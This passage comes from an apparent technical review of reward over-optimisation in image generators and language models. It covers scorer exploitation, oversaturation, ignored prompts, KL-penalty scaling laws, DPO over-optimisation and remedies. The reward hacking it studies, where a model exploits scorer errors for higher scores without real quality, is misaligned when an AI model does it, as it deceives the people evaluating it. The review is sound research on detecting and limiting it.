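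| Method | Uses the scorer's gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | Human preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

Reward-weighted training gives more weight to the original model's high-scoring images. RAFT, which repeatedly trains the generator on its own highest-scoring outputs, diverged here.

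ReFL got by far the highest ImageReward score but came fourth in human evaluation, a sign of over-optimisation. It also pushed the score much further than the other methods, so the result may reflect the amount of optimisation more than the use of gradients. DRaFT is a fairer comparison, because its score was close to the policy-gradient model's and people still liked its images less. But the policy-gradient method was also protected by a very tight clipping range and by continued ordinary diffusion training on 12 million images filtered to an Aesthetic Score threshold of 6. That extra training acts as a realism term and could explain some or all of the method's lead. RAFT came last even though it didn't use the scorer's gradient.

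There is also a theoretical reason to doubt a general difference between the two methods. If the gradient runs through the whole denoising process and neither method has a realism term, both estimate the slope of the average score, so they have the same optimum and differ only in how noisy their estimates are. A policy gradient gets one number per image, and in the pixel example above, a random change moved the score by only 0.0035 points. It would be very hard for a policy gradient to find a direction that depends on thousands of tiny coordinated changes.

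An optimiser finds larger errors much more easily. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image had a visible artefact and the other didn't. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 of them, barely better than chance, and Aesthetic Score did so in only 84. Training on either score does little to discourage artefacts, whichever type of gradient it uses. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes scores that keep rising late in GRPO-style training while artefacts appear and colours become oversaturated. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also treats both reinforcement learning and direct fine-tuning as vulnerable to reward hacking, but uses the term to mean that the generator ends up producing only a small range of images. Kim and Sim mention seeing less hacking with Flow-GRPO, but don't analyse why.

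The hypothesis is therefore plausible for adversarial directions but has little support beyond them. A good test would give both kinds of method the same realism term, stop them at the same score and ask people to compare the images.

### A fly that disappears, and MIRA's remedy

Zhai and colleagues used DNO to maximise Aesthetic Score for the prompt "generate an image of a fly". The resulting image scored highly but didn't show a fly. Aesthetic Score doesn't take the prompt into account, so leaving out the fly isn't penalised, and this could have happened even if the score measured beauty perfectly. DNO's average score of 9.04 also suggests extrapolation, since even scores above 6.5 were rare among LAION's filtered images.

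DNO already had a realism term, a penalty on improbable noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that constraining the noise is insufficient, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their proof uses a toy process in which each step multiplies the current value by $\theta$ and adds fresh noise. The KL divergence between the outputs from two starting points is then proportional to the squared distance between those points, and the constant of proportionality grows without limit as $\theta$ does. This rules out a general guarantee that nearby starting points give similar outputs, but it doesn't show how trained generators behave. A very different image can also still be a good picture of the same subject.

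Their own method, MIRA, puts the penalty on the images:

$$\max_z\; r(x_0,c) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_\theta(x_0\mid z,c)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_0\mid z_0,c)\big],$$

where $z_0$ is the original noise, $z$ the optimised noise and $\beta$ the strength. This divergence is intractable for images, so the algorithm uses a substitute. At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates the gradient of the log density of its images. MIRA squares the length of this gradient, weights it by the step's noise variance and adds up the results. The penalty is $\beta$ times the total for $z_0$ minus the total for $z$.

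Two very different images can have the same total, and the difference can be negative, which a KL divergence can't be. A low penalty therefore doesn't prove that the images have stayed close. An independent measure, such as the CMMD distance between sets of images, is more convincing. Zhai and colleagues used CMMD to compare each method's outputs with 900 ordinary ones from the same generator, and found a distance of 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA.

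In a study with 100 volunteers, people also preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons when both methods optimised Aesthetic Score on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL, a larger generator, with HPSv2 as the scorer, MIRA won only 55.75% of comparisons with DNO. On the faster SDXL-Turbo, it won 63.35% against ReNO, another noise optimiser.

It is much less clear that MIRA beats picking the best of 50 random images. MIRA repairs much of the damage that DNO does, but best-of-n causes little of that damage. MIRA's mean Aesthetic Score was 5.65, well below the 6.11 of best-of-50. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred MIRA's images to those of best-of-50 62% of the time, but only 53.3% of the time (24 of 45 prompts) when the two methods had equal computing time. A more elaborate sampling method, DAS, beat MIRA under the same time limit. The instructions to GPT-4o also favoured images without vibrant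 colours, extreme sharpening or oversaturation, which are typical faults of over-optimised images.

### One target for prompts with different limits

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trace exploitation to the training objective. Many methods, they write, minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R^k(x),$$

where $R^k$ is the score from scorer $k$, $w_k$ is its weight and $C$ is a constant target for all prompts. But the highest score that an acceptable image can get varies from prompt to prompt. When Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, the ranges of scores differed. Suppose $C = 0.9$, and the best acceptable image scores 0.9 for one prompt and 0.7 for another. Training on the second prompt can gain the missing 0.2 only through the scorer's errors.

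The constant can't be the cause in the loss as written, because it has no effect on the gradient, so training with $C = 0.9$ and with $C = 100$ would be identical. The score goes past 0.7 because the loss has no stopping point. A shared target would matter if the loss stopped falling once the score reached $C$, or if it measured the squared distance from $C$. Training would then stop pushing up the first prompt's score at its limit but keep pushing up the second's.

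They formally define an image as hacked if some scorer rates it above every acceptable image for the prompt while people rate it below all of them. In their proof that a global target leads to such images, they assert that quality falls once the score passes the limit, but don't derive this.

Ba and colleagues also blame weak scorers, those that predict human choices less accurately. In their tests, CLIP was right 60.3% of the time and HPS 72.9%, against 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP. The two strong scorers come from earlier work by an overlapping team, as does one of the two test sets. Some of their own figures also don't fit this explanation well. For one prompt, human experts saw hacking from step 200 of training and attributed it to HPS. But between steps 100 and 500, as the images got worse, the HPS score fell from 0.256 to 0.224, while the score from ICT, a strong scorer, rose from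 0.78 to 0.87.

Their remedy gives each prompt its own targets. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and the method keeps an image unless another image scores at least as well on every scorer and better on at least one. The scores of the kept images form the Pareto frontier. Training then moves the scores of new images towards this frontier using optimal transport, a technique that matches two sets of points with the smallest total distance between them. At intervals, GPT-4o checks for early signs of damage, removes the weak scorer responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. Once only strong scorers remain, the targets come from newly generated images. The generator has already reached every target score, which limits extrapolation, but taking the top few of 50 images still favours images that the scorers happen to overrate.

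Ten annotators compared the results on 300 prompts. They preferred the method's images 76% of the time over the untuned generator's, 61% of the time over those from training on HP alone, and 80% of the time over those from one weighted mixture of all four scorers with a global target.

Another comparison, by Ba and colleagues, tests the proposed cause more directly by measuring how often a tuned model's image beat the untuned model's on all four scorers at once. With a global target, this happened 12.4% to 13.4% of the time, depending on the weights. A weighted target for each prompt, without optimal transport, gave 13.7%, and the full method gave 17.1%. These figures suggest that most of the gain came from parts of the method other than the per-prompt target, but they could miss a later collapse because the paper reports each baseline at its best checkpoint.

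## What image generators produce when only the score counts

The faults in over-optimised images depend on which scorer guided the training. Hong and colleagues tested this by training one generator separately on four rewards and comparing the resulting images.

### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues used Janus-Pro-1B, a generator with about a billion parameters that builds an image token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. They trained it with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps on a fixed set of prompts. The rewards were HPSv2 (HPS), an object detector called Grounding DINO that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt, and a mixture of HPS and the detector. They also tracked several other scorers during training.

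| Reward | What rose | What fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Correct objects, match to the prompt | Vivid, oversaturated colour |
| Object detector | Its own score | Predicted preference, aesthetics | Bare scenes centred on the objects |
| Prompt-match scorer | Its own score | Predicted preference, aesthetics | Bare scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and detector | Moderate, steadier gains | Less than with single rewards | Still oversaturated |

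PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. It has the same purpose as HPS but was trained on different people's choices, so the lack of a consistent rise when HPS was the reward suggests that much of the gain in HPS was specific to that scorer.

The charts for the HPS run stop at step 1,200 because the metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. If HPS also fell, the collapse was a breakdown of training rather than exploitation, which raises the score. The evidence of exploitation comes from the earlier steps, when HPS was rising but the images were matching their prompts less well.

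All four runs also produced distorted structures, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues treat this as a universal form of reward hacking. But small generators make such mistakes without any preference training, and the paper's measure of freedom from artefacts did not rise meaningfully under any reward. This shows that the rewards didn't remove the distortions, but it is weaker evidence that they caused them.

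Results on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the images, support the same conclusion for the small model. Training it on HPS raised its realism rating from 0.36 to 0.45. Janus-Pro-7B, a larger version, started with a higher rating, but training on the same reward lowered it from 0.55 to 0.47 and also reduced the model's overall WISE score. A scorer that can still improve a weak generator may therefore make a stronger one worse. If GPT-4o's ratings are treated as the true reward, the 7B run meets the formal condition for reward hacking given earlier, but the 1B run doesn't.

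### A test on 202 pairs, and a repair

Hong and colleagues tested whether the scorers could detect distortion, using the 202 image pairs mentioned earlier, each with one clean image and one with an artefact. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Clean image scored higher | Flawed image scored higher | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
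| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Prompt-match scorer | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Object detector | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

Guessing on 202 pairs would give 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.035. HPS is indistinguishable from guessing, while Aesthetic Score is 2.4 standard errors below 0.50 and probably favours the flawed images. For a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. When the detector and the prompt-match scorer give the two images different scores, they usually score the clean one higher. But they give equal scores to more than 70% of pairs, so the artefact goes unpenalised in those pairs.

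The last row is the repair, a reward built from a vision-language model that answers questions about images. ArtifactReward asks the model whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

If "no" has a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. Only the wording of the question changes; the model's weights stay fixed. The procedure starts with a one-line question and tries it on about 200 labelled images. It then examines a sample of the mistakes, rewrites the question to address them, keeps the versions that fit the labels best and repeats. One resulting question instructs the model to look at lighting, object placement and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate styles and surreal elements. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 test pairs were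 separate from the images used to tune the question, so 0.80 may be too high an estimate for new images.

They then added ArtifactReward to HPS and trained again. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on WISE.

| Training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

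Realism improved substantially in both model sizes, but aesthetics declined somewhat, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what people want. For the 1B model, the benchmark's overall score rose from 0.359 to 0.380, but that score gives realism twice the weight of aesthetics. With those two weights swapped, the scores would be almost equal, at 0.375 and 0.377. The comparison used model judges rather than human raters, who could have settled the question. The judges may also identify artefacts by the same criteria as ArtifactReward, since it too comes from a vision-language model.

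### Attractive images that ignore the prompt

HPSv3 predicts human choices better than the older scorers, and when Ma and colleagues used it to rank whole generators, its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.94, but it was still exploited. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, Lim and Gandelsman (2026) left the image generator unchanged and trained a language model to choose its settings. These included the wording of the prompt at each stage of denoising, a negative prompt (a list of things to avoid) and the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the image.

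When the language model learned to rewrite prompts for the generator FLUX.1, with HPSv3 as the reward, its images beat those from the default settings on HPSv3 in 67.5% of comparisons. Gemini, used as a second judge, preferred them in only 12.5%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figures were 65.4% and 37.7%. Changing the guidance scale produced a smaller gap in the same direction. With learned negative prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, however, the images won on both measures. Rewriting the prompt did the most damage, possibly because it gives the optimiser the most freedom to drop something the user asked for.

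When Lim and Gandelsman trained negative prompts for FLUX.1 on Gemini's verdicts, the images won 62.3% of comparisons according to Gemini and 35% according to HPSv3. That disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. A prompt for a White House hallway in the style of black-and-white film is a better example, because anybody can check which image follows it. HPSv3 gave a colour image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. From that gap, the plain Bradley–Terry formula predicts that about 84% of people would choose the colour image.

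A realism term can't easily correct this. A colour photograph of a hallway is as realistic as a black-and-white one, so a discriminator that compares images with photographs, without using the prompt, wouldn't reject it for being in colour. Keeping the generator fixed didn't help either, although Lim and Gandelsman expected it to limit reward hacking. They suggest that a vision-language model could first check whether an image follows the prompt, and HPSv3 could then score only how it looks.

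Other scorers have their own biases. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a general bias towards bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people, and *NormGuard* (2026) also reports over-sharpening and unnatural lighting. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), generators added people to scenes when the prompt didn't mention any, and drifted towards anime when it didn't specify a style.

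Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, saw a drift in the opposite direction. Several of them work at Arena, whose website lets people vote between the outputs of competing models. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, on either PickScore or their own scorer, which had learned from about five million votes. In both cases the score kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then declined. They also inspected 205 failures from a run that combined predicted preference with checklists of what the prompt required. The two recurring faults were garbled text that nobody had requested and photorealism where the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration.

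Their remedy uses detectors for these two faults, but an image earns nothing for passing them. If $z$ is the preference reward after standardisation and $v$ is 1 when a relevant detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the generator receives

$$\bar z = z - v\max(z,0).$$

An image with $z = 1.5$ keeps its reward if it is clean and gets 0 if a detector flags it. An image with $z = -0.5$ keeps that value either way. When Ban and colleagues instead rewarded clean images directly, the trained model beat the original in 52.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini, compared with 63.5% with the veto. With PickScore as the preference reward, the figures were 41.9% and 57.1%. ArtifactReward also rewards clean images directly, so it might work better as a veto too. However, the same recipe without detectors had slightly higher overall win rates, at 64.2% and 58.1%, and the best results came from averaging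 the weights of the two models.

### Scorers that mark down richer images

Optimising for HPS makes images more striking than they should be, but a scorer can also discourage detail. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) reported a "scoring paradox" in which scorers that use CLIP or BLIP, another model that relates images to text, often score detailed images lower than plain ones. The paper also introduced ICT and HP, the two strong scorers from the Pareto-frontier experiments described earlier.

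In one experiment, a language model expanded short prompts into detailed ones, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo generated images from both versions. All the images were scored against the short prompts. CLIP's score fell from 0.340 for images from the short prompts to 0.326 for images from the detailed ones, and ImageReward's fell from 0.955 to 0.914. Aesthetic Score, which doesn't take the prompt as input, rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

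Their explanation treats CLIP's score for image $v$ and text $t$ as roughly

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}},$$

where $I(v;t)$ is the information that image and text share, and $I(t)$ and $I(v)$ are their totals. Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information, and a plain image contains 16 and shares 9 with the prompt. Its score is $9/\sqrt{160} \approx 0.71$. A richer image with 25 units that shares 9.5 scores $9.5/\sqrt{250} \approx 0.60$, although it covers more of the prompt. The formula is an approximation of CLIP's behaviour and not a derivation from its training, but it does explain why extra scenery could cost points.

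The paradox is strong for CLIP and much weaker for scorers trained on people's choices. HPSv2's average score fell only from 0.277 to 0.276, and PickScore's from 22.03 to 22.01. In a separate test, PickScore scored the image from the expanded prompt above the better of two ordinary images 75% of the time, and HPSv2 did so 72% of the time. For this test, Ba and colleagues assumed that the images from expanded prompts were better instead of asking people about each pair, but someone who types "a red apple" may not want an orchard added to the image.

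Results from Ban and colleagues suggest that the value of extra detail depends on the prompt, so a scorer that always rewards it or always penalises it will be wrong for some users. When they penalised unrequested additions on every prompt, their model won 60.5% of comparisons with the original. When they applied the penalty only to prompts that called for strict adherence, it won 64.2%.

Training a generator on the scorers did clearer damage than using them only to score images. With CLIP as the reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo collapsed. Its result on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects, colours and positions are correct, fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Training on PickScore distorted style and colour, and accuracy on GenEval's colour questions fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Yet the PickScore model had the highest Aesthetic Score of all the trained models compared, 6.92, so a researcher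 checking only Aesthetic Score would have concluded that PickScore had worked best.

### Detecting exploitation without a true score

Human ratings are the most direct check. Ban and colleagues entered their final models in Arena's public contest, where voters compare two images without knowing which models made them. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points. Under the usual Elo formula, the new version would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The margins of error were 14 and 13 points, so the gain is much larger than chance would explain.

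Such tests are slow and expensive, so researchers tend to save them for a finished model. The live results cover the finished recipe and an earlier stage of it, but not the models trained on preference alone, whose decline is the evidence of exploitation. Only two AI judges evaluated those models, and they disagreed. Gemini preferred the model trained on Arena's scorer to the original 50.7% of the time and the PickScore model 46.1% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 41.7% and 51.7%, respectively. All four figures come from the best of five saved checkpoints, which hides some of any later decline.

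Smaller studies are often too imprecise to detect a moderate fall. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) used pairwise human judgements on 30 prompts. With one verdict per prompt, the 95% margin around an even result would be about 18 percentage points. *ROCM* (2025) recruited ten people to judge 300 image pairs, which would reduce the margin to about 6 points if the judgements were independent. It also reports that preference peaked and then fell as regularisation weakened, but the ten participants saw only the best model for each reward, so their votes can't show where the decline began. Raters who see one pair at a time may also fail to notice that a generator now puts a person in nearly every scene.

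A held-out scorer costs almost nothing to run, so it can follow the whole of training. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the training score and a held-out PickScore first rose together, and then PickScore stalled or declined. The weakness of the method is that the held-out scorer may have the same errors as the one in training. In the earlier example of picking the best of 100 images, half of the winner's expected score of 3.55 was error. Suppose a second scorer has errors of the same size, with a correlation of $\rho$ to the first scorer's. Its expected score for an image that the first scorer rates $s$ is

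$$\mathbb{E}[S_2\mid S_1=s] = \frac{s}{2}+\rho\,\frac{s}{2}.$$

With $\rho = 0$, the second scorer gives the winner an average score of 1.77, which is its true expected quality. The average rises to 2.66 with $\rho = 0.5$ and to 3.55 with $\rho = 1$, at which point the second scorer doesn't help detect the overestimate.

Many scorers are built on CLIP, so they are likely to share errors. According to *ReNO* (2024), HPSv2, PickScore and CLIPScore all use the same size of CLIP image encoder, ViT-H/14, while ImageReward uses BLIP. Aesthetic Score also takes its input from CLIP. If CLIP fails to represent an image feature, any scorer built on it will have difficulty judging that feature. PickScore tends to follow aesthetic appeal more than the details of the prompt, which *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) attributes to CLIP's limited ability to represent how objects relate and to the open-ended question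 annotators were asked. In the 202-pair test, HPS and Aesthetic Score were no better than chance, while ImageReward was right about two-thirds of the time. These results are consistent with a shared weakness inherited from CLIP, although the scorers also differ in their training data.

*DiT-Reward* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the backbone, the pretrained model on which a scorer is built. It compares HPSv3 with a scorer trained on the same mixture of preference data but built on an image generator. Generators trained with the two scorers developed different biases. The scorer built on an image generator seemed better at structure, and HPSv3 seemed better at following text. A held-out scorer should therefore be a better check if it has a different backbone, even if both scorers were trained on the same people's preferences.

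PickScore can expose errors in a scorer even when the two share a backbone. It failed to rise consistently when Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, and it fell when Kim and Sim trained on HPSv2 without their remedy. A fall in a related score is quite good evidence of exploitation, because shared errors would have pushed it up. For the same reason, a rise is much weaker evidence of real improvement.

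Using several scorers helps if their errors differ. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) chose starting noise that should score well on HPSv2, then counted how many of 100 prompts improved on HPSv2, HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward, separately and together. If the three scorers not used to choose the noise gave random, independent preferences, all three would favour the new image for one prompt in eight. That would rise to one in two if their random preferences always matched, so agreement means little without some idea of how closely their errors are related.

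Testing an image generator on prompts outside its training task can reveal declines that the training score doesn't show. In *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text in images. Two of the methods, AWM and DiffusionNFT, raised the text score on test prompts of the same kind from 0.56 to 0.97 and 0.96. But on DrawBench, a separate set of general prompts, they lowered the average ImageReward score from 0.82 to −0.85 and −0.97.

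When the same researchers trained on PickScore, every preference score on DrawBench rose with every method they used. ImageReward went from 0.82 to at least 1.23, and Aesthetic Score from 5.41 to at least 5.92. ImageReward's rise is more reassuring because its backbone differs from PickScore's. Aesthetic Score also rose while Hong and colleagues' images were becoming oversaturated, so its rise here could come from oversaturation too. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove a scorer's bias. If it gives colour images higher scores when the user asks for black and white, it will probably do so on DrawBench too.

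## Comparison with reward-model over-optimisation in language models

The most careful measurements of over-optimisation come from research on language models. Work on image generators has taken its vocabulary and many of its remedies, especially the KL penalty, from that research, so it matters which of the measurements also hold for images.

### A scorer that stands in for people

Measuring true preference throughout an optimisation run takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold scorer, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy scorers, with 3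 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold scorer.

One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer described a pothole and got a gold score of 0.55, more than the sponge, so the gold scorer makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

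### The two curves

They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For small changes, KL grows like a squared distance, so its square root behaves like a distance. With the original model's average score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

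For best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the rate at which the gold score first rises, and $\beta$ controls how fast that rise turns into a fall. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, $\beta$ multiplies a logarithm, so the decline is more gradual, and the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there.

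Best-of-n has a KL divergence that anyone can calculate without running a model. Rank every possible answer by its score and let $u$ be its percentile, from 0 to 1. A random answer has a uniformly distributed $u$, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. The average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 64$ this is $4.159 - 0.984 \approx 3.17$ nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), so $d \approx 1.78$. For $n = 60{,}000$ it is only about 10 nats, because each doubling of $n$ adds roughly 0.7. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. The best of 64 scores 1.15 and the best of 60,000 scores 1.16, so almost a thousand times as much sampling barely raises the score.

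Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. It predicted the gold scores well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

The coefficients roughly correspond to two of the ways an optimiser finds errors. Picking lucky errors makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, and Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to this effect. As in the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 images, this effect alone can't make the gold score fall, at least when quality and errors are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to answers unlike the proxy's training data. They didn't test this interpretation of the curves separately.

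KL is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning had a far higher KL than best-of-n at the same gold score, and some of that KL may have been unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

### Scorer size, data and the KL penalty

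With the amount of data fixed, larger proxies were harder to exploit. The coefficient $\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as proxy size increased, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ hardly changed. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

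More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't make up for having too few comparisons. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold may be specific to their setup, because other internal results contradicted the finding that it was similar for large and small proxies.

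Of Gao and colleagues' results, the one on the KL penalty raises the most doubt about realism terms. At any given KL, adding the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalised runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL and stopped sooner, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues add that this result could depend heavily on the training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

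A later experiment shows that training with a penalty can change more than the stopping point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed reference model at penalty strength 0.06 with one that is periodically reset to the current model, at strength 0.3. Each reset allows another multiplication by $e^{S/0.3}$, and five multiplications give the same theoretical optimum as a single stage with $e^{S/0.06}$. The proxy scores were similar at that point, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. Since the optimum is the same, the difference must come from how training approached it. Resets made little difference in another experiment with three runs of each method, where the average win rate was 30.4% with an ordinary KL penalty and 30.6% with resets.

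### Over-optimisation without a separate scorer

Direct alignment methods train the language model on people's choices without first building a reward model. Their starting point is the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{S/\lambda}$. Rearranging it gives a score in terms of the model's own probabilities:

$$S(x) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

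The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model by putting the difference between the two scores into the Bradley–Terry loss. IPO uses a squared loss, and SLiC uses one that is zero once the difference is large enough.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested all three methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. For every method, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, the best result often came after only 25% of the first pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation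 with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The results confirm the hump and the usefulness of $d$, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better.

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate scorer. Its loss depends only on how much training changes the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected answer's changes this ratio by a factor of four. Cutting the preferred answer's probability to a half of its original value and the rejected answer's to an eighth has the same effect on the ratio, so the loss is identical. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other answers, which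 may not appear in any comparison. Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to this kind of freedom. They also found little or no relationship between how well a DPO model ranked pairs and how good its summaries were.

### Errors that a KL penalty can't contain

A KL penalty discourages rare outputs, but some scoring errors are large enough to outweigh it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

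Suppose one output in $t^3$ has an error of more than $t$. Now change the generator so that such outputs make up one in $t$. They add at least $t \times 1/t = 1$ point to the average score. For $t = 100$ the change costs about 0.08 nats, and for $t = 1{,}000$ only 0.013. The optimiser can therefore gain the same point, or many more, at a KL as close to zero as it likes, while the average true quality stays about where it was. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by one point costs at least 0.5 nats. (A chi-squared penalty, the alternative that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, would charge more as $t$ grows.)

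Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the optimal policy instead rises without limit as the penalty weakens. They therefore checked whether the scores of real reward models looked heavy-tailed. The scores of Starling 7B, a language reward model, were close to normal on 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. Its scores on random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would raise the score. If a policy produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the original model would be 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

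This doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, since light tails and independent errors should have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, and they give an example of how easily this can happen. In it, a scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the very highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre outputs. Light tails alone therefore don't rule out a fall in gold scores, and it is more useful to ask which outputs a scorer gets wrong.

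### How far a set of comparisons can take a model

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much the amount of training data helps. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. After $M$ comparisons and within a KL budget of $K$, the average gain in quality is at most

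$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

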